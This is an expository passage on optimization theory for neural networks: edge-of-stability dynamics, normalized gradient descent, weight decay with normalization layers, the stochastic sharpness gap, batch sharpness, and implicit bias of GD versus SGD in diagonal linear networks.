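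The lower bound for GD holds for every step size, but only because the proof replaces the model with its linear approximation, which is accurate when the initial weights are very large. A linear model has the same curvature everywhere, so a limit on sharpness cannot favor one solution over another. The comparison leaves open how well GD would perform at the edge of stability from smaller initial weights, where the curvature can change.

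These results also depend on noise that persists at a perfect fit. In ordinary mini-batch SGD, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so when all the errors are zero, the gradient noise is zero. Damian and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD started at a perfect fit stays there, even if that fit generalizes poorly.

### Deterministic methods that keep flattening

Oscillation can also persist without randomness. Normalized gradient descent divides each gradient by its length, so its steps have length η even next to a minimum, and it jumps back and forth across the valley instead of settling.

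In the valley ½cx², the gradient has a length of about c|x|. Dividing by it turns the usual change in c, −½ηx², into −η|x|/(2c). Two consecutive positions lie on opposite sides of the floor and η apart, so |x| averages η/2, and c falls by

η²/(4c)

per step on average. Going from c = 4 to c = 2 takes about 24/η² steps, or 240,000 with η = 0.01. The drift is slow, but it does not stop at a threshold.

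In *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) prove this for general smooth losses with a surface of minima. Normalized GD follows gradient flow towards the surface for about 1/η steps. It then moves along the surface for about 1/η² steps, in the direction that lowers the logarithm of the sharpness fastest. The gradient lines up with the top eigenvector during this phase because dividing by a shrinking gradient raises the effective step size until the steepest direction becomes unstable.

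The theorem assumes that the largest eigenvalue differs from the second, that the oscillation along the top eigenvector is not too small at the start of the second phase, and that η is small. Arora and colleagues also had to add an occasional random disturbance of size η¹⁰⁰ to prevent exceptional cases in the proof. In their experiments, the predictions held without the disturbance, so it appears to be needed for the proof but not for the drift.

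They found the same behavior for GD with a constant step size on √L. Taking the square root turns the rounded valley floor into a kink, so the slope does not shrink to zero as the weights approach the minimum. Whether GD with a constant step size converges therefore depends partly on the shape of the loss.

The two-weight network shows why normalization makes such a difference. Under plain GD, the imbalance u² − v² stops shrinking as the error goes to zero. A step of normalized GD multiplies the imbalance by

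1 − η²/(u² + v²)

which does not contain the error, so the imbalance keeps shrinking even when the fit is nearly perfect. Constant steps would leave a permanent oscillation. Josz removes it by lowering the step size slowly, for example in proportion to 1/k^(1/4) at step k. The squared step sizes then still add up to infinity, which is enough to drive the imbalance to zero, while the oscillation dies out. Josz proves that with such a schedule, and small enough initial steps, normalized GD almost surely converges to one of the two flattest minima of (xy − 1)². Convergence to a flat minimum in this example needs neither noise nor a large final step size.

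### Normalization layers and weight decay

Many practical networks have a built-in mechanism with a similar effect. With normalization layers, such as batch normalization, multiplying the weights before them by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, study networks in which this holds for all the weights together. They combine it with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

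w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

where λ is the strength of the decay. Only the direction of w affects the output, but its length ‖w‖ affects training. Doubling the length halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four. Let S₁ be the spherical sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling w to length 1. The ordinary sharpness is then S₁/‖w‖², and a minimum is stable when

S₁ < 2‖w‖²/η

approximately, for small ηλ. Near a minimum the gradients are small, so weight decay shortens w and lowers the right-hand side. Eventually any minimum with positive S₁ becomes unstable, and the weights start to oscillate. The gradient is always perpendicular to w, so large gradients lengthen w and raise the limit again. Then the oscillation fades and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, the oscillation moves the weights along the set of minima towards lower S₁, while the ordinary sharpness stays near 2/η.

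Lyu and colleagues prove that for small ηλ, the direction of w approximately follows a flow that lowers S₁ for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). Their proof needs a distinct largest eigenvalue and a random disturbance of the starting direction, comparable in size to rounding error.

For linear regression with batch normalization, they show that the flow ends at the same solution from every start, the perfect fit whose linear coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, whereas gradient flow can end at any perfect fit. GD differs from gradient flow here even when η is arbitrarily small, because weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective step size until training reaches the edge. A small nominal step size therefore does not guarantee that a normalized network with weight decay will stay away from the edge.

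A VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 with full batches reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps. Over roughly 47,000 further steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy climbed to 84.3%. Removing either normalization or weight decay eliminated the effect. The first, smaller gain fits the theory well, but the larger one came during an instability that a theorem about small, regular oscillations does not describe.

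### The implicit gradient penalty

Finite steps also affect training well below the stability threshold, without any oscillation. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this effect by comparing one step of GD with gradient flow over the same training time, η. Gradient flow moves the weights by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. GD uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step, so it makes only the first movement. To find a flow that matches GD more closely, Barrett and Dherin changed the loss so as to cancel the second term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the required loss is

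L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

GD therefore behaves approximately like gradient flow with a penalty on steep slopes. The mismatch after one step is of order η³, compared with η² for gradient flow without the penalty. Because the penalty describes how GD differs from gradient flow, measuring it depends on using gradient flow as the reference. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which uses this known penalty to test a method for measuring implicit regularization, notes that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would give a difference of exactly zero.

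The penalty and its gradient, (η/2)H∇L, are both zero at every minimum because ∇L is zero there. The penalty therefore cannot move the weights along a set of minima, whereas label noise can. Barrett and Dherin state that the penalty does not help GD escape from local minima, and Mohtashami and colleagues make the same point when they argue that large steps have effects beyond this penalty.

The penalty also fails to reproduce the stability threshold. On a quadratic with curvature a, the modified flow multiplies the error by exp(−ηa − ½η²a²) in each interval of length η. When ηa = 0.1, this factor is 0.9003, which is closer to GD's 0.9 than the original flow's 0.9048. When ηa = 2.2, the modified flow shrinks the error to about 1% of its value, but GD multiplies it by −1.2 and diverges.

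The penalty can still influence which minimum a run reaches by changing the path to it. In the two-weight network, the penalty equals (η/4)r²(u² + v²), where r is the error. To leading order, this explains why each step of GD shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²r². Barrett and Dherin found that larger step sizes led to minima with smaller weights in this network, and they argue that such changes in path can also change the end point in overparametrized networks. With small steps, the change may be slight. From u = 1 and v = 0, with a target of 1 and η = 0.1, GD removes about 4% of the imbalance before the error disappears, after which the imbalance stays fixed.

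## How much flattening gradient noise adds to step size

When networks train on mini-batches, their sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and it settles lower with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found this ordering by batch size in every setting they tried, all of them image classification with squared error. Cohen and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that step size and batch size both affect sharpness under SGD, but there was no theory to predict the level at which it would settle.

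The gap between full-batch and mini-batch sharpness measures how much flattening the gradient noise adds. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis derive a formula for this gap by adding noise to the self-stabilization equations.

### The same oscillation at a lower sharpness

As before, x is the displacement along the top eigenvector, y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, α is the upward pressure on the sharpness from the loss gradient, and β is the squared length of ∇S. Let ζ be the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A step of SGD gives

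x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

and, on average,

y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

Once the sharpness has settled, the average of x² is therefore 2α/β, just as in full-batch GD.

The average of x² must also stay constant from one step to the next. The noise is independent of the current x, so squaring the first equation and averaging gives

average of x′² = average of (1 + ηy)²x² + η²σ²

Liao and colleagues treat y and x² as uncorrelated and replace y with its average, ȳ. Setting the average of x² to 2α/β on both sides then gives

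(1 + ηȳ)² = 1 − η²βσ²/(2α)

When the noise is weak, the left side is close to 1 + 2ηȳ. Hence

ȳ = −ηβσ²/(4α)

and the sharpness settles at 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α). The second term is the stochastic sharpness gap.

Without noise, the oscillation can keep a steady size only if each step multiplies x by −1, which requires a sharpness of 2/η. At a lower sharpness it would die out, but random kicks from the noise can make up for the decay and sustain it. Noise therefore lowers the sharpness at which the forces balance, but doesn't change the total downward push on the sharpness.

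In the earlier numerical example, η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000, so the threshold is 200 and the average of x² is 0.01. Noise with σ² = 16 opens a gap of 0.01 × 10,000 × 16 / 200 = 8, and the sharpness settles at 192. Each step then multiplies x by −0.92, which takes about 0.0015 off the average of x², and the noise puts 0.0016 back. (The small mismatch comes from the weak-noise approximation.)

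### Where the formula breaks down

Since α is in the denominator, the predicted gap grows without limit as α approaches zero. The weak-noise approximation fails long before that. With the same η, β and σ², solving the equation for ȳ with and without the approximation gives:

| α | Gap from the formula | Gap without the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 55.3 |
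| 8 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | no solution |

At α = 1, the formula gives a sharpness of −200, which is meaningless for a valley. The problem already begins at α = 8, where the kicks from a single step are enough to keep the average of x² at 2α/β. For any smaller α, the noise pushes the sharpness down harder than the loss gradient pushes it up, so no balance exists and the sharpness drifts downwards, as it does with label noise at a perfect fit.

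The theorem in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* excludes this case by limiting the noise variance to a multiple of α^(3/2)/(ηβ), which shrinks faster than α. It also treats α and β as constant while the sharpness is at its equilibrium.

In a real run, α has the loss gradient as a factor, so it tends towards zero as training converges. If the network can fit every example exactly, the mini-batch noise vanishes too, and the outcome depends on whether α or the noise shrinks faster. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (Marusic, Wenger et al., 2026) contrasts this with noise that can persist at a perfect fit. In its method, each step draws M random versions of the weights and averages their gradients. In a small network, the sharpness roughly followed (2/η)/(1 + 1/M), so with a single draw per step it was about half of 2/η.

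### Measurements by batch size

Liao and colleagues trained the small tanh network that Cohen and colleagues had used, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared error and η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at these levels:

| Batch size | Sharpness | Gap below full-batch GD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190.8 | 17.0 |
| 100 | about 200 | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 207.4 | 0.4 |
| 2,500 | 207.9 | none |
| 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 | – |

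Full-batch GD settled at a sharpness slightly above the threshold 2/η = 200, so the gap was measured from GD's level. With batches of 100, the sharpness was lower than under GD but not below 2/η.

Larger batches reduce the noise variance, and if α and β stay the same, the gap should shrink in proportion. If examples were independent, both would be proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. In the measurements, both fell faster, the gap roughly as B^−1.27 and the noise variance as B^−1.21. This is partly because sampling is without replacement. A batch of 1,000 contains a fifth of this training set, so its gradient has about 20% less variance than the average of 1,000 independent draws.

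Andreyev and Beneventano found no such power law in their own runs, but they measured the gap from 2/η. In the tanh network, that gap would be about 9 at a batch size of 50, zero at 100 and negative at 1,000, which no power law fits. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of baseline.

The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness settled at about 131 with batches of 50 and at about 202 under GD. In a fully connected ReLU network, the gap was about 16, close to the tanh network's.

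The formula predicted the gap less well when the step size changed. If α, β and σ² stayed the same, quadrupling η would quadruple the gap. With batches of 200, raising η from 0.005 to 0.02 instead reduced the gap from 4.27 to 2.29. The other quantities evidently change with η, so predicting the gap at a new step size requires measuring them again.

The experiments also did not test the absolute size of the gap. The theory requires α on the smooth path that SGD oscillates around, but Liao and colleagues measured it at the weights SGD visited, where it was often negative. Their results support the direction of the effect and its link to the noise variance, but not the factor 1/(4α).

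With cross-entropy, the same convolutional network never reached the edge of stability. Its sharpness peaked at around 95 and then fell to around 15, and the batch size made no meaningful difference. The formula does not apply to a run like this, because the sharpness is never near 2/η.

### Batch sharpness

SGD can become unstable while the full-batch sharpness is still below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano explain this by looking at the loss that each step actually uses. Let g be the gradient of one mini-batch's loss, and let H, here, be the Hessian of that same loss. To second order, a step of SGD changes the mini-batch's own loss by

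−η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg

Averaged over mini-batches, this change is negative as long as

(average of gᵀHg) / (average of ‖g‖²) < 2/η

The left-hand side is their definition of batch sharpness. It measures the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along the step SGD takes on that mini-batch. The condition does not guarantee stable training, because the next step uses a different mini-batch.

In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered near 2/η at every batch size. The full-batch sharpness stopped at a lower level that depended on the batch size.

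Changing the settings partway through training gave stronger evidence. Doubling the step size made the loss spike if batch sharpness was already above the new value of 2/η, but not if it was still below. Reducing the batch size also caused a spike once batch sharpness had reached 2/η. A smaller batch changes neither the full-batch loss nor 2/η, so full-batch sharpness cannot explain why the run became unstable.

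These spikes are more informative than oscillation alone, because gradient noise can keep SGD oscillating even around a stable minimum, as label noise does.

Liao and colleagues also measured batch sharpness, with less clear results. At a batch size of 100 and a threshold (2/η) of 200, they report a batch sharpness of about 183, a full-batch sharpness of about 200, and a GD level of about 208. They describe batch sharpness as clustering near 2/η, but it was about 17 below, roughly twice the gap of 8 that the theory was meant to explain. The full-batch sharpness was closer to the threshold, so this measurement does not support the claim that batch sharpness is the quantity that settles there.

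Their definition may account for part of the shortfall. They divide gᵀHg by ‖g‖² for each mini-batch and average the results, giving every mini-batch equal weight. Andreyev and Beneventano average gᵀHg and ‖g‖² separately before dividing, which gives more weight to mini-batches with large gradients. For example, a network with one weight might have two possible mini-batches, with losses 50x² and 150x². Their curvatures are 100 and 300. Averaging the ratios gives 200, the same as the full-batch sharpness. Dividing the averages gives 280, because the steeper loss has three times the gradient.

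The curvature along a gradient also depends on the gradient's direction. If 8.5% of a gradient's squared length lies in flat directions and the rest lies along the top eigenvector, the curvature along that gradient is 183 when the sharpness is 200. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that batch sharpness can fall below the full-batch sharpness as batches grow.

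### How the two accounts fit

The example with two mini-batches also shows how varying curvature destabilizes SGD. Each step multiplies x by either 1 − 100η or 1 − 300η, with equal probability. The average of x² shrinks only if η is below 0.008, whereas full-batch GD converges for any η below 0.01. At η = 0.008, full-batch GD is stable up to a sharpness of 2/η = 250, but SGD in this example reaches its limit at a full-batch sharpness of 200.

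Batch sharpness does not mark this limit exactly. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that, for quadratic losses, gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η. Here η = 0.0075, so the threshold is 267. Batch sharpness is 280, yet the average of x² shrinks by 19% per step. The theorem therefore needs further conditions, and the evidence for batch sharpness comes mainly from the experiments.

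A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, connects varying curvature with the gap formula. Let S be the average curvature along the top eigenvector and V its variance between mini-batches. If this variation is the only source of noise, the average of x² stays constant when

S + V/S = 2/η

The gap is V/S, or about ηV/2 when it is small. In the gap formula, a mini-batch whose curvature differs from the average by k adds kx to the gradient noise. The noise variance is then V times the average of x², so σ² = 2αV/β, and the formula gives

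ηβσ²/(4α) = ηV/2

which is the same result. In the numerical example, σ² = 16 would correspond to curvatures with a standard deviation of 40 between mini-batches.

This part of the gap stays finite as α approaches zero because α cancels. The breakdown comes from noise that remains at x = 0, where the examples' gradients still differ.

The two accounts conflict over noise that leaves the curvature unchanged. The formula predicts that any noise with variance along the top eigenvector will keep the sharpness below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, either equally in all directions or independently for each parameter, and the sharpness did not settle well below 2/η, although it did under SGD. The sharpness also settled well below 2/η when they instead weighted the examples randomly, which varies the curvature as well as the gradient.

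This does not refute the formula, because neither kind of Gaussian noise necessarily matches SGD's variance along the top eigenvector. In a network with two million weights, noise spread equally over all directions has one two-millionth of its variance along each. A decisive test would match SGD's variance along the top eigenvector while keeping the curvature the same for every step.

### Full-batch training that matched SGD

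These results concern sharpness, but researchers originally credited gradient noise with good accuracy on new data. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues tested whether a standard ResNet-18 needs it. They compared SGD with full-batch training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using random augmentation in both cases:

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
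| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a larger step size | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With clipping, a penalty and a doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with a stronger penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which restricts how far the weights can move in one step. Full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's only once it included clipping. Much of its earlier deficit in accuracy therefore probably came from fitting the training data less well, rather than from a worse choice among equally good fits. With clipping, the deficit was just under two percentage points.

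A larger step size did not remove it. Doubling the step size lowered accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75% without the penalty, but helped when the penalty was included.

Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty by dividing the training set into fixed blocks and averaging the squared lengths of the blocks' gradients. This average equals the squared length of the full-batch gradient plus the variance of the block gradients. Full-batch GD already implicitly penalizes the first term, and mini-batch training also penalizes the second. The explicit penalty therefore reproduced, without randomness, an effect that SGD gets from its noise. Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had this effect.

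They also removed the randomness of augmentation by preparing ten augmented versions of every image in advance and training on this fixed, larger dataset. SGD reached 95.20%. Longer full-batch training reached 88.44%, and adding clipping and the penalty raised it to 95.11%. That last run was deterministic given its starting weights, except for rounding.

Full-batch training matched SGD's accuracy, so gradient noise was not necessary to reach it. But it did so only with clipping and a penalty that imitated part of the noise, so the experiments did not show that large steps alone were enough.

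SGD still reached 95.25% accuracy when it used the same mini-batches in the same order on every pass through the data, so random order was not essential either. Adding simple random noise to full-batch training did not come close to matching mini-batches. Noise proportional to the gradient raised accuracy from the 75.42% baseline to 79.25%, and noise of a fixed size lowered it to 61.41%. The benefit of mini-batches apparently came from the way gradients differ between groups of examples.

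More recent comparisons of full-batch and mini-batch training, such as the one in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness instead of trying to match accuracy.

### The step size's share of the flattening

For the small tanh network, results from two papers give a rough estimate of how much flattening comes from the step size and how much from gradient noise. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the sharpness reached a threshold of 300 but not one of 600, so without a limit it would probably have ended between the two. In the later experiments, full-batch GD with η = 0.01 held the sharpness at about 208, which is 92 to 392 lower than it would have been without a limit. Noise from batches of 50 lowered it by another 17. The step size therefore accounts for roughly 84% to 96% of the flattening, and its share would be higher with larger batches.

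The noise had a larger effect in the convolutional network, where it lowered the sharpness by 71. Calculating the step size's share of the flattening there would require knowing how sharp the network becomes without any limit. Even then, the effects of noise and step size could not be fully separated, because this gap appears only when the step size has already brought training to the edge of stability.

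With momentum, gradient noise can account for more of the flattening than step size does. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* found that, with a momentum parameter of 0.9, batch sharpness settled near 3.8/η for large batches but near 0.2/η for small ones. Momentum carries over noise from earlier steps, which with small batches lowers the stability limit to that of plain SGD with a step size ten times larger. With η = 0.005, the two levels are 760 and 40. A network whose sharpness would never exceed 500 would not reach the full-batch limit, so noise would cause all of the flattening. On 8,000 images, the small-batch level applied to batches of up to 16. According to the paper, much practical CIFAR-10 training falls between the two extremes.

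Even if we knew exactly how much of the flattening the step size caused, we could not infer how much it affected which function the network learned. Suppose the step size lowers the sharpness from 400 to 208 by rebalancing the weights without changing the function, and noise then lowers it to 191 by making the network rely on a different feature. The step size caused 92% of the flattening, but the noise caused all of the change in the network's behavior.

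Two runs can also reach the same sharpness with different solutions. The momentum experiments compared small-batch SGD with momentum to plain SGD with ten times the step size. The full-batch sharpness settled at about the same level in both runs, but the networks still differed in their weights and outputs.

Noise can even favor a solution that is not the flattest. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) tested SGD on a two-weight loss with two minima. SGD settled in the minimum where the gradient varied less between samples, although the other was deeper and broader.

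## A solvable model in which full-batch and stochastic training choose differently

In most of the networks measured so far, large steps and gradient noise both lowered the sharpness. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network in which they instead have opposite effects. As the step size grew, SGD found better solutions and full-batch GD found worse ones.

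### The network and a small example

A diagonal linear network multiplies each of its d inputs by two weights, uᵢ in one layer and vᵢ in the other, and sums the results. Its output is linear in the inputs, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, or β = u⊙v. In this section, β always means these coefficients and α is the size of the initial weights. Training minimizes the squared error on n examples. With more inputs than examples, infinitely many choices of β fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on new data. Even and colleagues generated labels that depended on only a few inputs, the true features, so a good solution is sparse, with most coefficients at zero.

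If GD adjusted β directly, starting from zero, any run that converged would reach the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, whatever the step size. That fit usually uses every input. Writing each coefficient as a product lets the step size affect which solution GD reaches.

Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, give an example with two training examples and three inputs. The inputs are (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both labels equal y. The third input occurs in both examples and can fit them alone. Each of the other two occurs in only one example, but together they also fit the data. With balanced weights, the two solutions compare as follows:

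| | Sparse fit | Dense fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | (0, 0, y) | (0.71y, 0.71y, 0) |
| Sum of absolute coefficients | y | 1.41y |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue (sharpness) | 2y | 1.41y |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2y | 2.83y |

The dense fit has the lower sharpness but the higher trace, a conflict that could not arise in the earlier two-feature example.

### How the path determines the solution

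Start every uᵢ at √2α and every vᵢ at zero, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. A step of GD replaces uᵢ by uᵢ − ηgᵢvᵢ and vᵢ by vᵢ − ηgᵢuᵢ. Adding and subtracting these gives

new (uᵢ + vᵢ) = (1 − ηgᵢ)(uᵢ + vᵢ)

new (uᵢ − vᵢ) = (1 + ηgᵢ)(uᵢ − vᵢ)

For very small steps, the repeated factors become exponentials, and the coefficient at the end of training is

βᵢ = −α² sinh(2Gᵢ)

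where Gᵢ is the sum of ηgᵢ over the run. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the vector G is one too. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, this is exactly the condition for β to minimize a certain function, the potential, among all perfect fits. The potential's derivative with respect to βᵢ is ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²).

Even and colleagues credit this result for gradient flow to Woodworth and colleagues (2020). When α is large, the potential behaves like a sum of squares. When α is small, it is approximately ln(1/α) times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and minimizing that sum tends to give sparse solutions. In the example above, the sum is y for the sparse fit and 1.41y for the other.

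Finite steps change α. Multiplying the two update equations shows that each step multiplies the imbalance uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ², as in the two-weight network. The imbalance starts at 2α². After training it is as if input i had started from a different size, αᵢ, given by

αᵢ² = α² exp(−Gainᵢ)

Gainᵢ = −Σ ln |1 − η²gᵢ²| ≈ Σ η²gᵢ²

where the sums run over all the steps. Even and colleagues call the αᵢ the effective initialization. They prove that if training converges to a perfect fit, that fit minimizes the same potential with αᵢ in place of α, apart from a correction that they treat as negligible. The result holds for any step size and any batch size. For small α, the potential is then approximately

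Σ (ln(1/α) + ½Gainᵢ) |βᵢ|

An input with large gradients during training has a large gain, which increases the penalty on its coefficient. With α = 0.1, ln(1/α) is 2.3, so a gain of 4.6 doubles that penalty.

### The scale and the shape of the gain

For both methods, the total gain is roughly proportional to η² times the sum of the losses along the run, so it grows with the step size and when training is slow. For Gaussian inputs, Even and colleagues find that the total gain is proportional to η divided by the batch size, the same ratio that Yang and colleagues use for the strength of gradient noise. If all inputs had the same gain, a larger total would act like a smaller α, and larger steps would help both GD and SGD find sparse solutions.

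The methods differ in how they distribute the gain. In the three-input case, the network starts with an output of zero, so both errors are −y. The gradients for the two training examples are −y(√2, 0, 1) and −y(0, √2, 1). Full-batch GD averages them before the squaring, which gives y²(½, ½, 1). SGD with one example per step uses them separately, and their squares average to y²(1, 1, 1).

Suppose these proportions last and the third input ends up with a gain of K. The gain then adds ½Ky to the potential of the sparse fit under either method. It adds 0.71Ky to the dense fit under SGD but only 0.35Ky under GD. So with SGD the gain favors the sparse fit, and with GD it favors the dense one. (This calculation is an illustration based on the first step, and it leaves out the correction.)

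Random inputs behave similarly. For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and batches of b examples, the expected squared gradient for input i at the start is

βᵢ*² + (‖β*‖² + βᵢ*²)/b

where β* is the true solution. The first term comes from the signal and exists only for true features. The rest comes mostly from chance correlations between inputs, which affect every input and cancel out as the batch grows. With three true coefficients of 1 and 20 examples, the values are:

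| Batch size | True feature | Other input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 20 (full batch) | 1.2 | 0.15 | 8 |

Full-batch GD therefore penalizes the true features most, precisely because its gradient identifies them so clearly.

Nobody has calculated the gain over a whole run, but Even and colleagues observed that the first few steps largely determine its shape. They fixed a solution with four true features and trained on 100 random datasets, each with 50 examples and 100 inputs. The gain was similar for all inputs under SGD, but under GD it was much larger for the true features than for the rest.

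### Opposite effects of the same change

The main experiment used 20 examples, 30 inputs, three true features and α = 0.1. Even and colleagues trained with a range of step sizes and measured the error on new data at convergence. With small steps, GD and SGD both performed like gradient flow. Larger steps lowered SGD's error and raised GD's. The total gain rose steeply for both as η approached the largest value at which they converged.

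Even and colleagues also measured the curvature of the final solutions and found that larger steps reduced the Hessian's largest eigenvalue under GD and its trace under SGD. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the weights balanced, the eigenvalues would be roughly twice the absolute coefficients. Lowering the largest eigenvalue would then spread the output over many inputs, while lowering their sum, the trace, would concentrate it on a few. Larger steps therefore led to flatter solutions under both methods, but only the lower trace favored the true coefficients.

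In this setting, a large step moved SGD towards the sparse solution and GD away from it, compared with gradient flow. Removing the noise while keeping the large step would therefore reverse the step size's effect on which solution is selected, rather than just weaken it.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes how noise can favor sparsity in the same kind of network. With large steps, the loss levels off above zero, and the persistent noise shrinks the unneeded coefficients exponentially. Lowering the step size afterwards lets the network recover the sparsest fit.

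### What happens at the edge of stability

From a small α, gradient flow ends close to the sparse solution. If that solution's sharpness is below 2/η, GD can settle there too. Otherwise, as Even and colleagues describe, GD follows gradient flow at first and then begins to oscillate. Near the sparse solution, both weights of every unneeded input and their gradients are close to zero, so only the true coefficients can oscillate noticeably.

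The update rule shows why they also shrink. Suppose ηgᵢ alternates between z and −z for a true feature with a positive coefficient. Two steps multiply that coefficient by (1 − z)²(1 + z)² = (1 − z²)², which reduces it by about 2% if z = 0.1. This makes the output slightly too small on average, so the gradient raises all the coefficients. In the three-input example, the gradient is √2 times larger for the third input than for the others. When this increase just offsets the third coefficient's shrinkage, the other two grow, to leading order, by a fraction of about 0.2z² per step.

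In a run with 50 examples, 100 inputs and two true features, Even and colleagues saw the coefficients of the true features oscillate and drift towards zero until the sharpness was just below 2/η. This drift made the network stable but moved it away from the correct solution. Under SGD, at step sizes just below SGD's own limit, all the coefficients fluctuated to a similar degree, and the network still recovered the sparse solution.

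Even and colleagues offer this account of the edge without proving it. Zhang and Karbasi (2024) proved part of it in *Criteria and Bias of Parameterized Linear Regression under Edge of Stability Regime*, for one training example with two inputs, where the true solution uses only the first input, with coefficient μ. In their version of the network, this sparse solution has sharpness 2μ, so GD can settle there only if ημ is below 1. They proved that in this range GD approaches the sparse solution as α goes to zero, even if the error changes sign at every step, so oscillation alone does not prevent recovery. When ημ is slightly above 1, the sparse solution is unstable. If the second input is weak enough, GD still converges, but to a fit whose distance from the sparse solution is at most proportional to ημ − 1. In their experiments, reducing α further did not remove this error.

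Zhang and Karbasi found that the second input also changes what happens as the step size increases. With a single input, which leaves just the two-weight network, GD went straight from ordinary convergence to divergence. With two inputs of different nonzero strengths, there was an intermediate range of step sizes where GD oscillated at first and then converged.

### A correction to the theorem

Even and colleagues neglected the correction in their theorem because it shifts a reference point by no more than α². Sanyal and colleagues point out that it can still matter at large steps. After all, the gain also acts by changing a quantity of size α². They write the correction as a second sum over the run, the drift:

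Driftᵢ = Σ [ln |(1 + ηgᵢ)/(1 − ηgᵢ)| − 2ηgᵢ] ≈ ⅔ Σ (ηgᵢ)³

The drift adds ½Driftᵢβᵢ to the potential. While a positive coefficient is growing towards its target, its gradient is negative, so the drift is also negative and lowers the penalty on that coefficient, which counteracts the gain.

The effect can be large. In the three-input example with y = 3.1 and η = 0.3, ηg on the first step is −0.93 for the third input and −0.66 for the others. The gain from this step raises the potential of the sparse fit by 0.60y more than that of the dense fit. Including the drift reduces this difference to 0.06y.

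Once the gradients alternate in sign, their cubes cancel and the drift stops growing, but the gain keeps growing. Sanyal and colleagues trained on the example at two step sizes. At η = 0.3, the threshold is 6.7, above the sparse fit's sharpness of 6.2, and GD ended near the sparse fit without reaching the edge. At η = 0.4, the threshold is 5, so the sparse fit is unstable. GD oscillated and relied more on the first two inputs, which it must do to settle.

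They also tested a larger problem, with 48 examples, 768 inputs and four true features, starting at η = 0.35. The potential with both terms correctly predicted the solution GD reached. Without the drift term, it predicted a much denser one. SGD with batches of 12 recovered the true solution about as poorly as GD. The batch size may be part of the reason. If the true coefficients are equal, the formula above gives initial squared gradients that are 4.3 times larger for the true features than for the others at a batch size of 12, compared with 1.5 times for single examples. Mini-batch training therefore does not necessarily have the even gain that helped SGD in the earlier experiments.

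A modified full-batch update did much better on the same problem. It gives more gain to inputs with small gradients, the reverse of ordinary GD, without using information about which features are true. It also reached the edge of stability, so neither large steps nor the absence of noise is enough to produce a dense solution. The preference for dense or sparse solutions depends on how the update rule treats large gradients.

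### Limits of the model

The contrast between GD and SGD also depends on the data. So far the input features had an average of zero. When Even and colleagues repeated their experiment with features whose average was 5, larger steps helped both methods. The shared average dominates the gradient and makes it nearly the same for every feature. With three true coefficients of 1, the expected full-batch gradient at the start has size 76 for a true feature and 75 for any other, so GD no longer singles out the true features.

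The proofs cover less than the experiments. The theorem about the potential assumes convergence, which Even and colleagues prove only for moderate steps. Their bound requires the product of the step size, the curvature of the data and the size of the coefficients to stay below 1/64, but a solution can become unstable only when this product exceeds about 1. They also assume a special initialization, with one layer at zero and all the weights in the other equal. With unequal initial weights, the potential would penalize some inputs more than others from the start.

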